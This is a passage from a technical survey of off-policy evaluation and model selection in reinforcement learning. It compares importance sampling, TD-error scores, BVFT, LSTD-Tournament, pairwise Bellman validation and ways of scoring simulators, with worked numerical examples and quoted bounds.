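The mistake comes from scoring an unseen action as zero, which helps or hurts a policy depending on where the reward scale puts zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example leaves the true ranking of policies unchanged, but policy A's estimate becomes about −0.5 and B's is always 0, so B always wins. If the rare action had been the worse one, B would still have won whenever the log lacked it. In the Michigan data, most patients survive, which gives a reward of +100, so a rule whose treatment pattern nobody followed would get an estimate of zero, far below the clinicians' 87.56. With that reward, importance sampling tends to favour policies that resemble current practice.

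Importance sampling can score the worse of two policies higher even when both are equally close to the behaviour policy. Doroudi and colleagues describe a chain of ten states. Going left gives a reward of 1 and returns to the start. Going right gives nothing until the last state, where it gives 10 every time. The behaviour policy chooses at random for 200 steps. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and the other goes right 99% of the time, so their importance weights have the same distribution, but the second policy is much better. With 1,000 logged episodes, importance sampling scores the first policy higher about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ to reduce variance, does so about 95% of the time. The behaviour policy seldom reaches the last state, but it does so often enough that someone reading the log would see the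 large reward and a simulator fitted to the log would capture it.

Episode length causes a similar bias. In another of their examples, an episode has either 2 or 80 steps with equal probability. Policy X nearly always takes the action that is rewarded in short episodes, and policy Y nearly always takes the one that is rewarded in long episodes. X's return is about 1.4 and Y's is about 39.6, but their median importance-sampling estimates are 0.98 and 0.01. A typical logged 80-step episode matches Y's preferred action about 40 times. Each match multiplies the weight by 1.98 and each mismatch by 0.02, so the episode's weight is around $10^{-56}$. Doroudi and colleagues reduce this bias by making a separate weighted estimate for each episode length and combining them. A hospital would face the same problem if one policy lengthened stays by keeping patients alive.

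They also show that selection is guaranteed to be fair if the sum of the two policies' largest possible weighted returns is at most $\sqrt{2n/\ln 2}$ times the gap between their true returns. In the 50-record example, meeting this condition takes about 14,000 records, although 69 are enough for fairness. To check the condition, the team must also guess the gap it is trying to detect.

### Squared TD error and double sampling

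Importance sampling needs a weight for each whole sequence of actions. A Q-function can be checked one transition at a time, and the obvious score is the mean squared TD error,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',\pi))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the logged data. The score needs no extra model, but it can reject the true Q-function however long the log is.

Take $\gamma = 1$ and a state $s$ that leads equally often to an end state with reward 1 and an end state with reward 0. The true Q-function is 0.5 at $s$, and 1 and 0 at the end states. A second candidate assigns 0.8 to all three states. On every transition from $s$, the true function is too high or too low by 0.5, so its squared error there is 0.25. Its error at the end states is zero. The constant candidate has no error at $s$, because it assigns the same value to $s$ and to the state that follows. Its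 squared errors at the end states are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34.

| Share of records from end states | Score of the true Q-function | Score of the constant 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| One fifth | 0.20 | 0.068 |

The wrong candidate wins whenever end states make up less than about 42% of the log. A complete episode visits $s$ once and an end state once, so end states make up half of a log of complete episodes, and the right candidate wins. The share falls below the threshold when enough records stop before the outcome, perhaps because patients moved to another hospital. The constant predicts a return of 0.8, but the true return is 0.5.

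van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write the score as a sum of two terms:

$$\text{squared TD error} = \text{squared Bellman error} + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(r + \gamma Q(s',\pi) \mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term measures how much the candidate's predictions vary across possible next states. It therefore penalizes a candidate that correctly distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, but not one that assigns every outcome the same value. For the diuretic patient in the first section, a single uncertain transition adds about 496 to the score of the correct Q-function.

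The score still favors flat functions when the data contain complete episodes. A candidate with 0.5 at $s$ and 0.75 and 0.25 at the end states scores 0.0625 on balanced data, half the true function's score. Choosing it does no harm here because its value at the starting state is correct.

If a team had two independent next states for the same state and action, it could remove the variance term by computing a TD error from each and multiplying the two errors. At $s$, the true function's two errors are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs, so the products average to zero. But a log normally has only one next state for each state and action, which is known as the double-sampling problem. A team can get a second sample from a physics simulator by resetting it to the same state, but it can't do this with a hospital patient. One way to avoid needing a second sample is to use the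 regression model from the previous section, which predicts each candidate's Bellman error, but the team then has to choose that model's settings. The next three methods try to avoid using such a model.

### BVFT: averaging within groups

With many records from the same state, averaging their targets $r + \gamma Q(s',\pi)$ before squaring would remove most of the noise. Large problems rarely offer repeated states. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, create artificial repeats by grouping states that the candidates value alike. Their algorithm is the Batch Value-Function Tournament, or BVFT. Xie and Jiang designed it to find the Q-function of the best possible policy, but it also works for a fixed target policy:

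1. Take two candidates, $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, and round their values to a chosen resolution.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under $Q_i$ and also under $Q_j$.
3. Replace each record's target $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$ with the average target in its group.
4. Compute the root-mean-square difference between $Q_i$ and these averages.
5. Repeat for every opponent $Q_j$, and give $Q_i$ its worst result as its score.

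In the example with $s$ and the two end states, comparing the true function with the constant produces three groups, one for each state. The targets at $s$ average 0.5, which matches the true function's value there, so the true function scores zero in a large log regardless of how many records come from the end states.

Comparing candidates in pairs keeps the number of groups manageable, because a grouping fine enough for all the candidates at once could have exponentially many groups in the number of candidates. Pairs are enough because each wrong candidate gets compared with the true function. In that comparison the true function is constant within each group, apart from rounding, and with good coverage it is the only function that satisfies the grouped Bellman equation. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may give meaningless results, but they can't improve a wrong candidate's worst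 result.

This was the first guarantee of its kind to assume nothing about the candidate functions beyond realizability, but it requires very strict coverage. Every action must have at least a fixed probability in every state, and the probability of moving to any next state, from any state and action, can be at most a constant $C_S$ times that state's share of the log. In a deterministic environment the probability of the next state is 1, so every state that can follow another must make up at least $1/C_S$ of the log. With a million such states, $C_S$ is at least a million. The condition also rules out the planted-state example of Foster and colleagues, because state Z follows logged states but has no records of its own.

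Xie and Jiang need the strict condition because grouping mixes the dynamics of different states, so errors can spread along paths that no real policy would follow. They construct a simple environment in which BVFT fails under the more common maximum-ratio condition. The guarantee also requires an amount of data that grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted regret as a fraction of the highest possible return, so halving the permitted regret takes 16 times as many records.

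The resolution is also hard to choose in practice. If it is too coarse, a group contains states with different values. If it is too fine, most groups contain a single record, the group average is that record's own target, and the score becomes the root of the mean squared TD error. BVFT then has the same bias it was meant to remove. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the score first falls and then rises as the resolution gets coarser, and they choose the resolution with the lowest score. This automates the choice, but it doesn't add records to the log. With values between 0 and 100 and a rounding error of 1, two candidates can produce thousands of groups. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data is why BVFT mostly performed the same as squared TD error in their experiment.

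### LSTD-Tournament: averages weighted by the candidates

A method can also average TD errors over the whole log, without grouping them. At $s$, the true function's errors of +0.5 and −0.5 then cancel. But real errors can cancel too, since a candidate that is too high in one place and too low in another may have an average TD error of zero. Multiplying the TD errors by a function of the state and action before averaging can prevent this. For the true Q-function, the average is zero whatever the multiplier, so any multiplier that gives a nonzero average shows that the candidate is wrong. Researchers call these multipliers critics.

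Liu, Zhao and colleagues use the candidates themselves as critics. They derive their selector, LSTD-Tournament, from LSTDQ, the linear method described earlier. LSTDQ finds weights $\theta$ that satisfy $A\theta = b$, where

$$A = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\phi(s',\pi))^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(s,a)\,r].$$

It normally needs someone to supply the features $\phi$. To compare two candidates, Liu, Zhao and colleagues use the candidates' values as the two features, $\phi = (Q_i, Q_j)$. If one of the candidates is the true Q-function, it is automatically linear in these features, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). Substituting (1, 0) for $\theta$ in $A\theta - b$ leaves two averages, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q_i\,\delta_i]$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q_j\,\delta_i]$, where $\delta_i$ is the TD error of $Q_i$. Both are zero if $Q_i$ is the truth. Taking the larger absolute value,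 and then the worst case over all opponents, gives the score

$$\mathcal{L}(Q_i) = \max_k \Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[Q_k(s,a)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\big]\Big|.$$

In the earlier example, when end states make up a fifth of the log, the truth scores 0 and the constant scores 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048, where 0.3 is the constant's average TD error at the end states. The method picks the truth over the constant for any share above zero. It doesn't require choosing a resolution or fitting a regression.

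If the true Q-function $Q_{i^*}$ is among $m$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the selected function's estimate of the return is off by at most

$$\max_{i \ne i^*} \frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. Halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT. The matrix $A_{i,i^*}$ is the two-by-two matrix $A$ for candidate $i$ and the truth, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest singular value, which is zero when the matrix can't be inverted. This term plays the role of a coverage condition. In the two-environment example from the previous section, both environments' Q-functions satisfy the Bellman equation everywhere in the log. The matrix for that pair is therefore singular, and the bound is infinite.

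The bound can also be infinite when the log covers every state well. Suppose state $x$ leads to state $y$, which repeats forever. All rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the true value is zero everywhere. A wrong candidate has $Q(x) = 1$ and $Q(y) = 2$. Its TD errors are 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 at $x$ and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at $y$. If $y$ makes up a share $p$ of the log, the candidate's average TD error with itself as the critic is

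$$(1-p)\times 1 \times (-0.8) + p \times 2 \times 0.2 = -0.8(1-p) + 0.4p.$$

This is zero at $p = 2/3$. The only other critic is the true function, which is zero everywhere and so detects no error. The wrong candidate therefore ties with the true function, and more data from the same behaviour policy doesn't break the tie.

A policy that starts at $x$ spends 10% of its discounted time at $x$ and 90% at $y$. With $p = 2/3$, its largest coverage ratio is 0.9 divided by 2/3, or 1.35, so coverage is excellent. With the target policy's own frequencies, $p = 0.9$, the average would be −0.08 + 0.36 = 0.28, and the selector would reject the incorrect candidate. So the proportions of states in the log can make this selector fail even when no state is scarce. Squared TD error avoids this failure here because the environment is deterministic and the errors −0.8 and 0.2 can't cancel once squared.

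The true values are all zero in this example, so the matrix is singular for every $p$, even where the selector works. We can avoid this by adding a third state $z$ that repeats forever with a reward of 1 at each step, so its value is 10. Both candidates value $z$ correctly. The wrong candidate still ties with the truth when the log has twice as many records of $y$ as of $x$, but the matrix is now singular only at that ratio.

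A team can estimate these matrices from its log for every pair of candidates, which it can't do with the coverage ratio. But a small singular value can mean either that the team can't use the log to distinguish two very different candidates or that the two candidates are nearly the same, in which case the choice hardly matters.

In their main experiments, Liu, Zhao and colleagues use a variant whose critics include the differences between candidates, each divided by its standard deviation in the log. van der Laan and colleagues show that this scaling can lead to a poor choice when the held-out data misses a rare state. Suppose two candidates differ by 10 in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data distribution and are almost identical elsewhere. The true standard deviation of their difference is about 0.32, but a sample of 1,000 transitions has a 37% chance of missing that state, in which case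 the measured standard deviation is close to zero. Dividing by it inflates small errors. In their counterexample, the scaled selector picks a clearly wrong candidate even though another is almost exact.

### Pairwise Bellman validation

van der Laan and colleagues start by asking which critic would be best. Their answer is the candidate's own error, $\Delta_i = Q_i - Q^\pi$. With that critic, the weighted average of the TD errors is

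$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\Delta_i(s,a)\,(\Delta_i(s,a) - \gamma\Delta_i(s',\pi))\big],$$

which, under a condition discussed below, is at least a fixed fraction of the candidate's mean squared error. Nobody knows $\Delta_i$, but if some other candidate $Q_j$ is the truth, then $Q_i - Q_j$ is exactly the critic required. If $Q_j$ is only close to the truth, the difference is close to the ideal critic. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, tries every opponent. With $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$, it computes

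$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h_{ij}(s,a)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\big]\Big| - \tfrac14\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h_{ij}(s,a)\,(h_{ij}(s,a) - \gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi))\big]\Big|$$

and picks the candidate whose largest result is smallest. The zero function also serves as an opponent, though the method can't select it.

The subtracted term penalizes large critics. The penalty isn't needed when the candidates include the true value function. In practice, though, every candidate is somewhat wrong, and without the penalty, comparing the best candidate with a very inaccurate one can give the best candidate a bad score. In an invented example, two states are equally common, all rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0$, so the TD error equals the candidate's value.

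| Candidate's values in the two states | Mean squared error | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.375 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (10, 0) | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |

Without the penalty, the method selects the second candidate, although the first is more accurate. The first scores badly because it is compared with the third, which has a much larger error in the same state. The average of the TD errors grows in proportion to the size of the critic, but the penalty grows with its square, so the penalty cancels the effect of comparisons with wildly inaccurate candidates. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the selected candidate's error can be any multiple of the best candidate's.

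The condition on the log is called coercivity. For the difference $h$ between each candidate and the best one, and also between the zero function and the best one, it requires

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(s,a)\,(h(s,a) - \gamma h(s',\pi))]\big| \ge \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(s,a)^2]$$

for some $\kappa$ above zero. Under this and some technical conditions, the selected function's root-mean-square error on the log's distribution is at most

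$$\text{error of the best candidate} + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,(\text{its Bellman error}) + \frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $c$ is a constant. This form is for independent transitions. If the records come from correlated trajectories, a smaller effective sample size replaces $n$. The bound concerns accuracy where the log has data, so turning it into a bound on the return also requires the log to cover the starting states and the target policy's actions there.

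Coercivity works better than the singular value when candidates are similar. For example, suppose a single state repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and two candidates assign it values of 10 and 10.1. Their two features are proportional, so the LSTD matrix is singular. But if $h$ is the difference between the two values, then $h(h - 0.9h) = 0.1h^2$, so $\kappa$ is 0.1 however close the candidates are.

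Pairwise validation doesn't remove the blind spot in the example with $x$ and $y$, though. The difference between the wrong candidate and the truth is the wrong candidate itself, so the left side of the coercivity condition is again −0.8(1 − $p$) + 0.4$p$. At $p = 2/3$ this is zero, so coercivity fails and the two candidates tie. Coercivity always holds, with $\kappa = 1-\gamma$, when the target policy generated the log and the data has settled into that policy's long-run frequencies. With other logs it may fail, but a simple sufficient condition is that $\gamma^2$ times the largest one-step coverage ratio is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ratio must be below about 1.02, so this condition is too strict to be much use in long problems.

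### What importance weighting adds

The example with $x$ and $y$ also suggests a solution, because the tie disappears under the target policy's own frequencies. The importance-weighted version of pairwise validation multiplies each record by the coverage ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. At $p = 2/3$ the weights are 0.3 for $x$ and 1.35 for $y$, and the weighted average is

$$\tfrac13 \times 0.3 \times (-0.8) + \tfrac23 \times 1.35 \times 0.4 = 0.28.$$

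Under these frequencies, coercivity holds automatically with $\kappa = 1-\sqrt\gamma$. Unlike the weights in ordinary importance sampling, these weights don't multiply over an episode.

However, the team has to estimate the ratios, and different estimation methods and settings give different answers. The team must therefore choose a set of ratios before it can choose a Q-function. van der Laan and colleagues do this with a second tournament, which checks whether each set of ratios is consistent with the flow of a policy from state to state. That tournament doesn't need coercivity, but it assumes that the log covers the starting distribution and every one-step move of the target policy, and that the candidate ratios are bounded. Errors in the ratios then carry over into the choice of Q-function, with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$ in the bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is 1,000, compared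 with 100 for ordinary sampling error.

To keep a few records from dominating, van der Laan and colleagues recommend discarding ratio estimates with a very small effective sample size and tempering the weights, which means raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. With $T = 5$, one of the settings in their experiments, the weights in the example become about 0.81 and 1.09, and the weighted average falls from 0.28 to about 0.08. As $T$ grows, the weights approach 1 and the blind spot returns. Tempering therefore lowers variance but gives up part of the protection against that blind spot. In their experiments, the best setting varied with the environment and the amount of data.

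Weighting can correct the proportions of a log but can't fill gaps in it. If $y$ has no records, there is nothing to multiply.

### Does a small Bellman error mean an accurate value?

These methods all assume that a Q-function which nearly satisfies the Bellman equation is nearly correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that this is often false. A candidate's Bellman error is its value error now minus the discounted value error expected next:

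$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',\pi)].$$

If a candidate's value errors at the current and next steps have the same sign, they largely cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a candidate that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. A candidate that is too high or too low by 1 at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, so the two get the same score even though the first candidate's value error is 100 times larger. When the average is weighted by how often the target policy visits each state and action, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, even with unlimited data and complete coverage.

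Bellman error is even more misleading when the log is missing records. If the log in the earlier example contains $x$ but not $y$, a candidate with $Q(x) = 9$ and $Q(y) = 10$ has zero Bellman error on the log, because 9 = 0.9 × 10. Both true values are zero. Conversely, a candidate with $Q(x) = 0$ and $Q(y) = -10$ predicts the return from $x$ perfectly but has a Bellman error of 9.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot tasks. They trained Q-functions for expert policies on logs collected by noisier versions of those policies. They compared FQE with Bellman residual minimization, which adjusts the whole function to reduce squared TD error. The tasks are deterministic, so double sampling is not an issue. The table gives results for the noisiest logs, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

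| Task | Squared Bellman error, residual minimization | Value error, residual minimization | Squared Bellman error, FQE | Value error, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On the reported averages, choosing the function with the lower Bellman error would select the less accurate one in all 25 comparisons, at this noise level and the four lower ones.

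This is a hard test for the score because one of the two candidates came from a method that minimizes it directly. Among functions trained by the same algorithm, Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error, both measured on the target policy's own data. The score may therefore be more reliable for comparing functions from a single algorithm than functions from different ones, at least when coverage is good.

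FQE's success on these logs depends on how its network generalizes to missing states. Suppose again that only $x$ is in the log, and that the network always assigns $y$ a value $k$ times that of $x$. Each round of FQE replaces $Q(x)$ with $0.9k\,Q(x)$. With $k = 1$, the value shrinks by a tenth per round towards the correct value, zero. With $k = 1.2$, it grows by 8% per round and is about 47 times its original size after 50 rounds. The regression fits its targets exactly in both cases, so the training loss doesn't show whether the value is shrinking or growing. Fujimoto and colleagues found that FQE's loss tracks value error no better than the Bellman error does.

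Liu, Zhao and colleagues accept the criticisms but still defend selectors of this kind. They argue that no clear alternative avoids the weaknesses of Bellman errors, and that the poor results often come from a lack of coverage, which makes the task hard for any algorithm. They also argue that researchers should judge a selector by the accuracy of the return estimate it leads to, rather than by how well its score correlates with value error.

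The point about coverage answers only part of the objection. Errors can cancel even when no data is missing, and FQE got much better estimates from the same logs, so those logs were usable. A theorem in Fujimoto and colleagues' own paper gives a stronger reply. It shows that the value error at any starting point equals the average *signed* Bellman error under the target policy's frequencies from there on, divided by $1-\gamma$. A score that squares the errors or takes their absolute values before averaging loses the signs needed to calculate the value error.

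LSTD-Tournament multiplies each TD error by the candidate's own value and averages the products before taking the magnitude. Suppose the true value is 50 everywhere, one candidate is too high by 100, and another is off by 1 at random. With many possible next states, their squared Bellman errors are the same. The first candidate's LSTD score is its value times its Bellman error, 150 × 1 = 150. The second's is about 1, because its errors cancel except where they are multiplied by the matching errors in its own values, so the selector correctly prefers it. Averaging doesn't help where records are missing. With only $x$ in the log, the candidate with values 9 and 10 has a TD error of zero on every record. It therefore ties with the true value function under squared TD error, BVFT, LSTD-Tournament and pairwise validation, and no reweighting of the records can change that.

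## Model-based methods: how they score simulators and where the score misleads

A team with several candidate simulators scores each one by how well it predicts the logged transitions, and keeps the best. It then runs the target policy many times inside that simulator and averages the returns. The score depends only on states in the log, but the simulated runs can reach states outside it.

*Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gottesman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a point that moves across a map towards a goal. Every step costs 1, and a wind that gets stronger towards the top of the map pushes the point sideways, away from the goal. The target policy's true return is −40, and the behaviour policy's is −53. One simulator has the correct size and direction for each step but no wind, and it predicts −18. Another copies the nearest logged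 transition that has the same action. It is realistic while the two policies follow similar paths, but it gets stuck where the paths diverge, never reaches the goal, and predicts −∞. A combination that copies logged transitions where it can and otherwise uses the windless simulator predicts −31, which is still too high because it leaves out the wind wherever the log has no data.

### Predicting the next state

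The usual score takes each logged state and action, simulates one step, and measures how far the simulated next state $\tilde s$ is from the logged one, $s'$. Liu, Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mu,\ \tilde s\sim P_i(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[d(s',\tilde s)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the candidate's dynamics and $d$ is a distance.

The ranking of simulators can depend on the units. Suppose simulator A gets a robot's height wrong by 0.1 metres and its speed right, while simulator B gets the height right and the speed wrong by 0.5 metres per second. With squared distance, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.25, so A ranks higher because its error is smaller. If the log gives height in centimetres instead, A scores 100 and B still scores 0.25, so B ranks higher.

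Random transitions cause a worse problem. Let the real next state have mean $m_*$ and variance $\sigma_*^2$, and the simulated one mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The two draws are independent, so the expected squared distance is

$$(m - m_*)^2 + \sigma_*^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The real variance adds the same amount to every candidate's score, but the last term penalizes a simulator for its own randomness. If all the candidates have the right mean, the least noisy one always gets the best score. The table shows this for a real noise level of $\sigma_* = 100$.

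| Simulator | Error in the mean | Its own noise, $\sigma$ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Too little noise | 0 | 10 | 10,100 |
| Too little noise, wrong mean | 90 | 10 | 18,200 |

Both wrong simulators score better than the correct one. More data doesn't fix this, and neither does better coverage, since it happens even when the target policy itself collected the log. This is the double-sampling problem again, with the simulator's variance in place of the Bellman target's variance.

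The choice of simulator can make the estimated return badly wrong. Suppose a robot falls whenever a random push is larger than 200 in either direction. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 100, one that large occurs on about 4.6% of steps, and the robot has less than a 1% chance of staying up for 100 steps. In a simulator where the standard deviation is 10, the robot almost never falls.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that the same bias affects scores that compare the values of next states instead of their coordinates. These scores favour simulators with too little variance even when the log covers the states and actions adequately. Their correction draws at least two simulated next states, estimates the simulator's variance from them, and subtracts it from the score.

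Applying this kind of correction to squared distance leaves $(m - m_*)^2 + \sigma_*^2$. This score no longer favors simulators with low noise, but it is the same for all simulators with the right mean, whatever their noise. Comparing values can separate them. For example, a fallen robot has a low value, so a simulator that produces too few falls gets the average value of the next state wrong.

### Predicting only rewards

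Some learned simulators use an internal representation instead of the recorded state, so their states can't be compared with the logged ones. Developers often score these simulators by replaying the logged actions and comparing the predicted rewards with the logged rewards, as in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a two-step example in which an incorrect simulator gets a better score than the true one.

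Mean squared error on predicted rewards can be lower for a wrong simulator than for the true one. Suppose the real environment moves from the start state to A or C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives 0 in A and 1 in C. The true simulator samples A or C independently of the real environment, so half the time it lands in the other state and its reward is off by 1, for a mean squared error of 0.5. A wrong simulator that always moves to a state B, where both actions give 0.5, is always off by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25. But a policy that goes left in A and right in C always gets a reward of 1, and the wrong simulator predicts 0.5 for it.

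This score can also fail in a deterministic environment. In another of Jiang's examples, the real reward depends only on the last action, and the wrong simulator gives the same rewards except for a reward of 100 for going right at all 20 steps. A log of random actions contains that sequence about once in a million episodes. The log still covers the real states and actions well, with a coverage ratio of at most 2, because both actions lead to the same next state. The wrong simulator's state includes a history of past actions, so comparing next states would reveal the error as soon as a logged episode went right.

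### Likelihood

Random transitions stop being a problem if a team can ask how probable each simulator considered the logged next state. The score is the average of $\log P_i(s'\mid s,a)$, and with unlimited data the true dynamics get the highest value. For normally distributed noise and a correct mean, the expected score is

$$-\ln\sigma - \frac{\sigma_*^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

plus a constant. When $\sigma_* = 100$, this gives about −5.1 for the correct noise level, −52.3 for $\sigma = 10$ and −5.4 for $\sigma = 200$. Too little noise now costs far more than too much, because it makes large movements in the log look almost impossible.

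Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that most complex simulators can't be scored this way, because they produce a next state without its probability. Even when the probabilities are available, a simulator scores −∞ if it gives any logged transition zero probability. A deterministic simulator gives zero probability to every next state except the one it predicts. If every candidate gives zero probability to at least one logged transition, they all score −∞ and the team can't rank them.

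According to Jiang, work with neural networks rarely uses likelihood and usually trains deterministic simulators to minimize the distance between predicted and observed next states. In linear control problems with normal noise of known size, minimizing squared distance is the same as maximizing likelihood. In other problems, a small distance is enough for accurate value estimates if the value function inside the simulator is smooth, meaning nearby states have similar values. The value function isn't smooth for a robot about to tip over, because a centimetre can decide whether it falls.

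### Using the candidates to check one another

Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose two selectors that need only samples from the simulators. They run the target policy inside each simulator $M_i$ to get its Q-function, $Q_i$, and estimate how badly $Q_i$ violates the real environment's Bellman equation. If the simulators have the correct rewards, the violation at a state and action is

$$\gamma\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[Q_i(s',\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_i}[Q_i(s',\pi)]\,\Big|,$$

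where $P$ is the real dynamics. A simulator's noise therefore matters only if it changes the expected value of the next state.

Estimating the expectation under $P$ runs into the double-sampling problem, but the team can use the simulators to avoid it without fitting a regression. The team can start from a logged state and action, take one step in a candidate $M_j$, and continue in $M_i$. The average return of these runs is the Bellman backup of $Q_i$ under $M_j$, which would be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation if $M_j$ were the real environment. If the true dynamics are among the $m$ candidates, one of the $m$ backups is correct.

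The regression-based selector scores each $Q_i$ as follows:

1. Compute all $m$ backups at every logged state and action.
2. Keep the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the logged targets, $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$.
3. Take the mean squared difference between that backup and $Q_i$.

The targets are the same for every backup, so their random variation adds the same amount to each distance and doesn't bias the comparison.

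The earlier example in which squared TD error rejected the true Q-function shows how this works. The starting state is now a patient's first day, and the two end states are that the patient has improved or has worsened. Each end state makes up a tenth of the log. Survival is worth 1, and improved patients always survive while worsened patients never do. The wrong candidate, with a value of 0.8 everywhere, comes from a simulator that gives both groups of patients an 80% chance of survival.

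For the wrong simulator's Q-function, the targets are 0.8 on the first day, 1 after improving and 0 after worsening. The true simulator's backup matches all three, so the selector keeps that backup, and the wrong simulator scores 0.068. For the true Q-function, both simulators' backups predict 0.5 on the first day, but only the true simulator's backup is right after improving or worsening. The selector keeps that backup, which equals the true Q-function, so the true Q-function scores 0 and wins.

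The sign-flip selector estimates the average absolute Bellman error. It reverses the sign of the TD error wherever $Q_i$ is below a backup $g$, averages the results, and takes the highest average over all the backups:

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{sgn}(Q_i - g)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\big].$$

The wrong simulator's TD errors are −0.2 after improving and 0.8 after worsening. The true simulator's backup gives the correct sign for each error, so both terms are positive and can't cancel as they can in LSTD-Tournament. The wrong simulator therefore scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the true simulator again scores 0.

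With probability at least $1-\delta$, the errors in the estimated return are at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{152\,C^\pi\log(4m/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\,C^\pi_\infty V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{n}}$$

for the regression-based and sign-flip selectors, respectively. The published statement of the sign-flip bound leaves out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it appears in the proof and belongs in the bound. The regression-based bound depends on the square root of the average coverage ratio, and the sign-flip bound on the maximum ratio itself. In the earlier case of a state that takes up 0.1% of the log and 20% of the target policy's time, the first factor is about 6.4 and the second is 200.

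Both guarantees are loose. With five candidates, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$, perfect coverage and 3,200 transitions, the regression-based bound allows an error 53 times the highest possible return. Reducing the bound to the highest possible return takes about nine million transitions.

The number of backups grows with the square of the number of candidates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use 128 simulated runs to estimate each Q-value. At that rate, a log of 3,200 transitions needs about 410,000 runs for one set of backups, or 92 million for all pairs of 15 simulators and a single target policy. They tested these selectors on sets of five simulators, which takes about 10 million runs. A team using these selectors must also be able to restart each simulator from any logged state, and all the simulators must use the same state representation.

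The selectors also depend on having the true dynamics among the candidates. The backup of $Q_i$ under its own simulator is $Q_i$ itself, so a candidate gets a perfect score of zero whenever no other simulator predicts its targets better. In the patient example, the wrong simulator would score zero if the true one were missing. Two simulators that agree on every logged transition but differ elsewhere, as in the two-environment example, both score zero even when one of them is true.

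### Global constants and local errors

In tests by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the one-step distance score worked well despite poor coverage when the simulators differed in gravity, but not when they differed in noise. This is probably because gravity is a global constant, though that explanation is inferred here from how the score works and was not tested separately.

Data from any moment a robot spends in the air helps identify gravity. If gravity is 9 metres per second squared in one simulator and 30 in another, their predicted speeds differ by 2.1 metres per second after a tenth of a second of free fall, wherever the robot is and whichever policy controls it. A log of clumsy hops can therefore identify the right value, which also applies in states that only a skilled policy reaches. The gravity candidates all had the same noise level, so the noise penalty was about the same for each. The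 log still needs some variety, because a robot lying on the ground provides little information about gravity.

The noise level is also a global constant, so a log from the wrong states still contains information about it. The distance score fails to identify the noise level because it favors low-noise simulators, and better coverage wouldn't fix that.

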